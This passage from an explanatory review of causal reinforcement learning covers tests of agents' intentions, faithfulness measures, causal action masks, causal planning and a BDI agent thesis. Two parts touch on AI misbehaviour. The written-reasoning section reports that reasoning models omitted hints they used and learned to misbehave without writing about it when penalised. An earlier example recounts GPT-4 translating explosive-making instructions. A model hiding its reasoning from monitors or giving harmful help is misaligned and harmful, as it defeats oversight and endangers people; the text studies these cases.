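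Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to the CoinRun agents. One agent had learned to run to the end of the level, and it still did so when researchers placed the coin directly in front of it. By the test's standard, it did not intend to get the coin, whereas an agent trained with coins in many places changed its behaviour and so did intend to get it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check every minimal set of outcomes, which would be infeasible.

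A Q-learner can fail the test for a different reason. If someone arranges for the door to open at the next step whatever the robot does, the robot still observes a closed door and presses. The behavioural definition then implies that the robot did not intend to open the door, even though the calculation above used its own Q-values. Conversely, Ward and colleagues accept that the definition may assign intentions to any system that adapts, such as a thermostat that stops heating when the sun warms the room.

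An intervention can also change more than the outcome. In one example, a user asked GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the addition also named the explosive in English, so GPT-4 may have recognised only then what the instructions were for.

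Even when the test works, it does not show that a policy is a BDI agent. The definition covers only the intention *with which* an agent acts, whereas a BDI agent's intentions are also commitments that guide its later actions.

### How studies measure faithfulness

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* introduces another explanation method, ExplainableSCM. It reports that the method's explanations are 82% more stable and that the method predicts the environment's dynamics almost perfectly. Like most of the results above, these figures give little evidence about the agent's own computation. The table shows what the main measures are evidence about.

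| Method | Main measures | Evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | Predictions of the next action by a program and by people | The policy's outputs |
| Yu and colleagues | Share of true causal dependencies recovered | The environment |
| Nashed and colleagues | Agreement between approximate and exact causes; users' preferences | A planner's computation; how convincing the explanations are |
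| VIPER | Reward earned by the tree | The policy's outputs |
| Ward and colleagues | Changes in behaviour after an outcome is fixed | How outputs respond to interventions |
| ExplainableSCM | Stability of explanations; prediction of dynamics | The method's consistency; the environment |

None of these measures shows that a trained network uses the causes named in an explanation. Briglia likewise notes that post hoc explanations rarely reveal the causal mechanisms behind an agent's behaviour.

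Yu and colleagues argue that their explanations are more faithful when the agent also learns with the help of the causal model. The policy is then trained on experience that the model simulates, but it is still a separate network and does not use the model to choose actions. The explanation therefore describes something that shaped the policy, but not necessarily how the agent now chooses its actions.

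A stricter test is to use the explanation to predict how the agent will respond to a change. If the robot presses the button *because* pressing opens the door, it should stop when someone visibly disconnects the button. A Q-learner whose state includes only the door would at first keep pressing. The explanation would then be wrong about how the robot chooses, even though pressing did open the door during training. An experimenter could also change the network's activations, as in the Sokoban studies, to see whether the supposed cause affects the action.

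### Written reasoning

Many language models trained by reinforcement learning write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Unlike the explanations above, this text can be part of the computation, because the model receives it as input when producing the rest of its response. But it may leave out things that influenced the result. In experiments from 2025, reasoning models often used a hint in their instructions without mentioning it in their reasoning. Other work from that year found that reading the reasoning made misbehaviour easier to detect, but that penalising suspicious reasoning during training could teach a model to misbehave without writing about it.

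Written reasoning is therefore useful but incomplete evidence of a model's causal knowledge. Researchers can test whether a decision depends on a written statement by editing the statement. Suppose a robot controlled by a language model writes "pressing the button opens the door" and then presses it. If the robot still presses the button after an experimenter changes the sentence to "pressing the button locks the door", the decision did not depend on that sentence.

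## Do agents do better with an explicit causal model?

An explanation added after training may have nothing to do with how an agent chooses its actions. If the agent uses an explicit causal model to choose them, people can read part of what goes into each decision. This doesn't necessarily make the agent perform better. Researchers have reported faster learning or fewer collisions in some experiments, but the gains are uneven, and few of the tests can show that causal knowledge produced them.

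### What researchers use causal models for

Surveys divide the field differently. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* uses five categories: learning causal representations, counterfactual policy learning, learning from existing records, transfer to new environments, and explanation. Besides aiding explanation, causal models mainly help agents explore, transfer what they have learned, and correct for misleading records.

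An agent can use a causal graph to decide which experiments are worth trying as it explores. Suppose the door has two motors, only one of which has power at any time, and an automatic selector always switches to the powered one. If the robot leaves the selector alone, the door opens every time. If the robot sets the selector itself, it picks the right motor only half the time. The power supply is a hidden common cause of the selector's position and the door's movement, so the robot loses information about which motor has power when it overrides the selector. Without a hidden common cause, setting the selector to its best position would be at least as good as leaving it alone. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a procedure that uses such reasoning to list, from the graph alone, every set of variables that might be the best one to control.

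Transfer relies on the idea that causal relationships still hold in new environments where mere correlations fail. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a self-driving car that trains in sunny California and learns that it is safe to accelerate under a blue sky. That rule fails in overcast Seattle, but speed and steering still affect the car in the same way on a bend.

If misleading records include the confounder, the learner can compare cases in which the confounder has the same value. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* also describes methods for hidden confounders, including *front-door adjustment*, which uses an observed step between the action and its result.

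Suppose a trolley blocks the door half the time, and an operator presses the button only when the way is clear. The log omits the trolley but records whether the motor runs. It runs after 80% of presses, and occasionally starts without one. The door opens only if the motor runs and nothing blocks it. In the log, 80% of presses open the door, but a robot that pressed regardless of the trolley would succeed only 40% of the time. The learner can calculate this from

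P(open | do(press)) = Σ P(m | press) × Σ P(open | m, a) × P(a)

where m says whether the motor runs and a whether the operator pressed. When the motor runs, the door always opens if the operator pressed and never opens otherwise. The operator presses half the time, so the inner sum is 0.5 with the motor running and 0 without it. The result is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The formula works because the trolley does not affect the motor and the button acts only through the motor. If the learner is wrong about either, the formula can give a false answer.

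When no such method applies, the survey recommends running new experiments or giving a range of possible values instead of relying on the correlation. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* also lists the consequences of incorrect assumptions among the questions researchers need to investigate.

### A mask that removes poor actions

Briglia describes a method that he developed with Lippi, Mariani and Zambonelli in 2024. An ordinary reinforcement learner still chooses the actions, but a causal model first removes some of the options. Briglia, Mariani and Zambonelli (2025), in *A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Causal Discovery and Inference*, give the steps for a version with several agents:

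1. Each agent acts in the environment, in these experiments at random, and records its observations, actions and rewards.
2. A standard program, the PC algorithm, infers a causal graph from the records. It uses statistical tests to decide which variables to link and then works out the direction of the links. The researchers allow arrows into the reward but not out of it.
3. The program estimates the probabilities for each variable, which turns the graph into a causal Bayesian network.
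4. During learning, the agent enters its current observation into the network. For each possible action a, it sets the action from outside, do(a), and calculates the probability of each reward.
5. It averages the rewards, weighted by their probabilities, to get a score for each action.
6. A mask removes actions that score below the 25th percentile. If any action scores above the 75th percentile, the mask removes all the others.
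7. The reinforcement learner picks from the remaining actions.

At the open door, *go* would score 1 and *press* 0, so the mask would leave only *go*. At the closed door, both would score 0, because neither brings an immediate reward, so the mask would leave both. The robot would still have to discover by ordinary learning that pressing leads to a reward one step later.

This focus on the next reward can hurt performance even when the causal model is correct. Suppose the robot also earns 0.01 for every step it waits beside the door. Waiting then has the highest score, so the mask removes *press* and *go*. The robot waits forever, for a return of 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1, although pressing would give a return of 0.878. Q-learning cannot correct the mistake because the robot can never press. The method therefore suits tasks with frequent, informative rewards, which all three tasks in the 2025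 study had.

The calculation also relies less on causal inference than its notation suggests. The agents act at random, so their actions share no hidden causes with the rewards. By Schulte and Poupart's argument, setting an action and observing it therefore give the same probabilities, and a table of average rewards for each observation and action would estimate the same scores. The graph can still reduce the number of samples needed for each estimate by showing which parts of the observation are irrelevant.

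Briglia reports that in the single-agent version, the agent needed substantially less experience to learn and explored more safely with the mask. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Exploration with Causal Models*, a short summary of this work, adds that an agent can learn the causal model in a simplified environment and reuse it in larger ones. The simplified environment focuses on actions that lead directly to success or failure, which are the actions that predicting the next reward can identify.

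*Learning by Doing* (2024) describes an action mask for tasks where one error can cause others. The method uses a causal graph of the errors to identify likely root causes, and the mask keeps the actions relevant to them rather than ranking actions by their next reward. The agent alternates between learning the policy and intervening to improve the graph, so later experience can correct an early mistake in it.

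### When several agents have to cooperate

Briglia and colleagues tested their multi-agent version on three simulated tasks that require increasing cooperation. In *navigation*, each agent must reach its own goal without colliding. In *flocking*, the agents circle a target as a group while avoiding obstacles. In *give-way*, they must let one another pass in a narrow corridor.

The researchers added masks to three learning algorithms. Under IQL, each agent learns alone. VDN learns from a shared reward, which encourages cooperation, and QMIX goes further by sharing what the agents learn. The researchers ran each combination ten times, with these results compared with the same algorithm without a mask:

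| Task | IQL | VDN | QMIX | Score of the causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Better | No clear gain | No clear gain | 0.146 |
| Flocking | Worse | Better | Better | 0.444 |
| Give-way | Worse | Better | Better | 0.0 |

The table gives overall rewards. On narrower measures, masks helped VDN agents get closer to their goals in navigation and reduced QMIX agents' collision penalties in flocking. The algorithms without masks were already close to the best possible reward on every task, so there was little room for improvement.

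Briglia and colleagues attribute most of the failures to each agent learning its causal model alone. Suppose a door opens only if two robots press their buttons at once, which earns each of them 1, while working alone earns 0.6. While both robots act at random, pressing succeeds half the time and so earns 0.5 on average. That estimate is correct for a partner that acts at random, but too low for one that has learned to press. Because 0.5 is less than 0.6, the mask removes *press*, and the robots never find out that they could earn 1 by pressing together.

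In a 2026 summary of a companion study, Briglia reports that independent causal models improved efficiency and safety when tasks required some cooperation, but that these gains shrank in strongly cooperative tasks. The table shows this pattern only for IQL. Masks improved the other two algorithms in give-way, the task that demands the most cooperation.

The scores in the last column make those improvements harder to explain. To choose settings for the causal models, the researchers multiplied four averages that measured how well the model reproduced a reference graph and predicted rewards. The best settings for give-way scored 0.0, so at least one of the four averages must have been at or near zero. Briglia and colleagues suggest that an incorrect model may explain poor results in give-way, because they relied on the learned models without checking them. But VDN and QMIX improved on the same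 task, perhaps because the model was still accurate for the few actions that mattered, or because restricting the choice of actions helped for reasons unrelated to causality. The reference graph is also uncertain, since the researchers inferred it from simulator data with the same algorithm.

### A causal network as the critic

In 2026, Briglia and his colleagues applied a causal model to the learning process instead of the list of options. In *actor–critic* methods, the policy is trained using value estimates from a critic, which is usually a neural network. They replaced this network with a Bayesian network of the reward function that handles continuous data and answers many queries in parallel. They report that agents learned more accurate values and needed less experience.

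This design avoids the mask's most drastic failure, because a poor estimate from the critic makes an action less likely but doesn't forbid it. In a standard actor–critic method, though, the agent no longer needs the critic after training, so the causal model shapes the policy but isn't used in the trained agent's decisions. Inspecting the model shows how the agent was taught to value its actions, but not how it now chooses them.

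### Planning when the environment may have changed

The agents in Richens and Everitt's theorems receive a description of each change to their environment. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan consider an agent that has to act while working out what has changed.

A *causal POMDP* splits the transition function into one factor for each state variable, conditional on that variable's causes. A distribution shift is an intervention that changes one or more of these factors. The agent has a set of possible shifts, including "no change", and keeps a joint belief b(s, σ), the probability that the state is s and the shift is σ. After taking action a and observing o′, it updates this belief:

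new b(s′, σ) ∝ P(o′ | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a; σ) × b(s, σ)

The sum runs over the previous states s, and ∝ means the agent then scales the results to add up to 1.

For example, suppose the robot knows that its button works either 80% of the time, as usual, or only 10% of the time because it has worn out. It considers both equally likely. If it presses once and the door stays closed, the probability that the button has worn out rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%. After a second failure, it is 95%. With a detour worth 0.6 available, the robot can compare several plans:

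| Plan | Value if the button is normal | Value if it has worn out | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the detour at once | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Press once, then take the detour | 0.828 | 0.576 | 0.702 |
| Press up to twice, then take the detour | 0.869 | 0.557 | 0.713 |
| Press until the door opens | 0.878 | 0.474 | 0.676 |

The best plan is to give up after two failures.

The value of each plan is a straight-line function of the probability that the button is worn out. The optimal value at each probability is the highest of these lines, so its graph is made of straight pieces and bends only upwards. Many planning programs for POMDPs depend on this shape. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, for plans with a fixed number of steps, the optimal value has the same shape when the agent is uncertain about the shift, so the same kind of program still applies.

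An engineer could get the robot's plan from an ordinary POMDP by treating the button's condition as hidden state. The causal model makes it easier to describe many possible changes, because each one alters only a few factors. Someone still has to supply the model, the possible changes and their initial probabilities. If the button has failed in a way that was not included, the robot will settle on whichever wrong explanation best fits its observations.

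The agent may also be unable to identify the shift. If a fair coin starts to land on heads 75% of the time, someone may be turning over half of the tails, or all of the tails and half of the heads. Both produce the same results. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, and it does not show how large a problem the method can handle in practice.

### A BDI agent with learned causal variables

BDI agents seem a natural place for an explicit causal model, because their beliefs are already readable. Lejeune (2025), in *CausalMind*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tried to build one. It starts from MindForge, an agent that keeps its beliefs, desires and intentions as text. After each observation, MindForge has a language model update them by filling in a template with a causal structure. Lejeune argues that this only imitates causal reasoning, and replaces the template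 with a trained model:

1. A text encoder turns the belief, desire and intention into lists of numbers, which a second step shortens.
2. A *normalising flow*, a neural network that can also run backwards, converts these numbers into what should be separate causal variables.
3. Another network uses the new observation to change some of the variables.
4. The flow runs backwards, and a decoder turns the result into a new belief, desire and intention in ordinary language.

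The method comes from BISCUIT, a system that finds causal variables in images. BISCUIT can separate two variables only if different events affect them, so the training data have to be varied.

The model describes the agent's own mind. It is supposed to learn that seeing a potato in the pan changes the agent's belief about where the potato is and makes "turn on stove" its next intention. It does not directly describe what turning on a stove does to a potato. Lejeune also generated the 200,000 training examples with a program that followed hand-written rules for updating beliefs, desires and intentions, so even a perfect result would only have recovered those rules.

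The model predicted the next beliefs, desires and intentions less accurately than Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older general-purpose language model that had no training on these examples. Lejeune found that the updates depended almost entirely on the previous action and very little on the agent's beliefs. The correct next action was "Move Around" in about 90% of the examples, and the model had learned to predict it nearly every time. Its score for actions fell from 0.95 to 0.36 on examples with a different correct action, and its score for desires fell from 0.73 to 0.20 on examples where the agent had just achieved its goal.

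Lejeune then tested the whole agent in a simulated kitchen, along with MindForge and Voyager, an earlier language-model agent. Each had up to 100 steps per task.

| Task | Voyager | MindForge | CausalMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an egg | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Fry an egg | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Serve a fried egg with toast | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MindForge also did better than CausalMind when agents worked in pairs, with one as the teacher. Two MindForge agents always picked up the egg, in an average of 5.8 steps, while two CausalMind agents took 9. The MindForge pair fried an egg in 20% of attempts and the CausalMind pair in none.

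Even the 80% in the table is not evidence of causal reasoning. The causal model kept outputting "Move Around", or something close to it, and a language model then translated that output into a simulator command. Lejeune observed that the agent made progress when this translation happened to produce a different action.

This design clearly failed, but its failure is little evidence about BDI agents with causal models in general. The training data were unbalanced, and all the agents had poor vision. They often put the egg in the pan and concluded that it was cooked without turning on the stove. A more direct test would compare the same BDI agent with and without a causal model of the kitchen that has named variables such as "the stove is on".

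### Other minds and past causes

An agent can also use a causal model to predict how others will react, as in the work of Ho and colleagues on modelling other minds. For example, a robot that knows what a cleaner wants could work out that the cleaner will move a trolley if the robot tells them it is blocking a door.

In *Multi-Agent Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer-Vitali proposes that agents share parts of their causal models. Each agent would model the variables it can access, and agents would have to agree on the variables they have in common. This addresses the weakness of the independent masks. The paper sketches an application to transport and energy use in cities but reports no experiments.

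Other researchers use logic to let an agent reason about what caused a particular event. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (Khan and Soutchanski, 2019) starts from a list of actions and a set of rules for what each action requires and changes. In its example, turning damages a driverless car if a hacker has corrupted its collision-avoidance system. The car drives to one intersection and turns, a hacker corrupts the system, and the car drives to the next intersection and turns again, which damages it.

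To find the causes, a program looks for the action after which the damage appeared and never went away, which here is the last turn. It then works out that, for this turn to be possible and do damage, the car had to be at the third intersection with its system corrupted just beforehand. The program looks for the action after which both conditions held, and repeats the procedure until it reaches the start. The causes are the two drives, the hack and the last turn. The turn at the second intersection is not a cause, because the system still worked then.

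The car may know about the damage and every action in the list without knowing what caused the damage. If it cannot rule out that its system was corrupted from the start, the damage may have happened at the first turn. Khan and Soutchanski use such a case to prove that an agent can know what happened without knowing why.

This kind of reasoning could help a BDI agent repair a failed plan. But the paper is work in progress and reports no experiments. Its method assumes that agents observe every action and requires a person to write the rules. The paper shows how an agent can use explicit causal knowledge, but not how the agent could learn it.

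### Variables, wrong graphs and larger tasks

All of these methods need a set of variables before they can link causes to effects. Briglia and colleagues took theirs from the simulator, Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the planner has them, and Lejeune tried and failed to learn them from text. The model can only represent links among the variables it is given. If the robot's variables leave out the power supply, the model cannot contain an arrow from it to the door, however much data is available.

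An agent with a wrong causal graph can do worse than an agent with no graph. Suppose the program that builds the robot's mask leaves out the arrow from the state of the door to the reward. The network then averages over open and closed doors, so *go* always scores higher than *press*. The mask therefore removes *press* even when the door is closed, and the robot keeps walking into the door. Without the mask, it would have learned the right policy. A safer design would let the robot's experience override the graph, for example by making low-scoring actions less likely instead of forbidding them.

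Explicit networks also require more computation as tasks grow. In the multi-agent study, the time to infer a graph could rise steeply with the number of links per variable, and exact calculations in the finished network can grow exponentially with its size. Briglia and colleagues therefore kept only the one or two strongest readings from each agent's distance sensors and sorted every measurement into ten bins. Two obstacles at slightly different distances may then fall into the same bin, although only one is close enough for the agent to hit.

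Other methods use causal relationships without building such a network for every decision. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* identifies which parts of the state affect the reward, and uses this to generate extra training data and guide exploration. The paper reports that this consistently outperformed existing methods across 39 simulated control tasks, some of which used camera images. This suggests that causal methods can work beyond small grids. With camera images, though, the variables may be features that a network has learned, and people would still have to find out what they mean.

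A team led by Yang Yu at Nanjing University has a theoretical argument and an algorithm for using causal models when an agent learns from existing records. According to an April 2025 AlphaGalileo press release, *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models*, the team showed that a world model with causal structure can generalise better than one without it. A model that ignores irrelevant variables has fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns, but this benefit depends on finding the right structure in the records.

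### Are the comparisons fair?

Agents with a causal model often get other advantages too, such as extra experience. In the multi-agent study, Briglia and colleagues collected between 500,000 and a million random samples for the causal versions before reinforcement learning began, and they do not report giving the other agents the same additional experience. They also tuned the number of samples, bins and sensor readings for the causal models. A model from a simplified environment can be easy to reuse, but somebody has to design that environment, and the agent's experience there counts toward its total training experience.

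Results also depend on the choice of benchmark. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* introduces four algorithms and 11 test environments, which the same team designed to contain problems such as misleading features and hidden confounders. One algorithm, CausalPPO, closed at least 99.8% of the performance gap that misleading features had caused, but it ignores such features "by construction". PACE earned 65% more reward than its baseline when there was confounding. A third algorithm closed 101% of the gap between a standard learner and an "oracle", which means that the oracle was not a true upper limit or that chance played a part. These results show that the algorithms can solve the problems they were designed for. They are weaker evidence about how often those problems occur elsewhere, or how the algorithms perform when nobody knows which features are misleading.

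A fairer test of the action mask would compare three agents with the same total experience and tuning effort: one with no mask, one with a mask based on ordinary reward prediction, and one with a mask based on a causal graph. If both masks helped equally, the benefit would come from predicting rewards rather than from the graph. The experimenters should then change something the agents did not control during training, such as the wiring between the lamp and the button, because a correct causal graph should help most after such a change.
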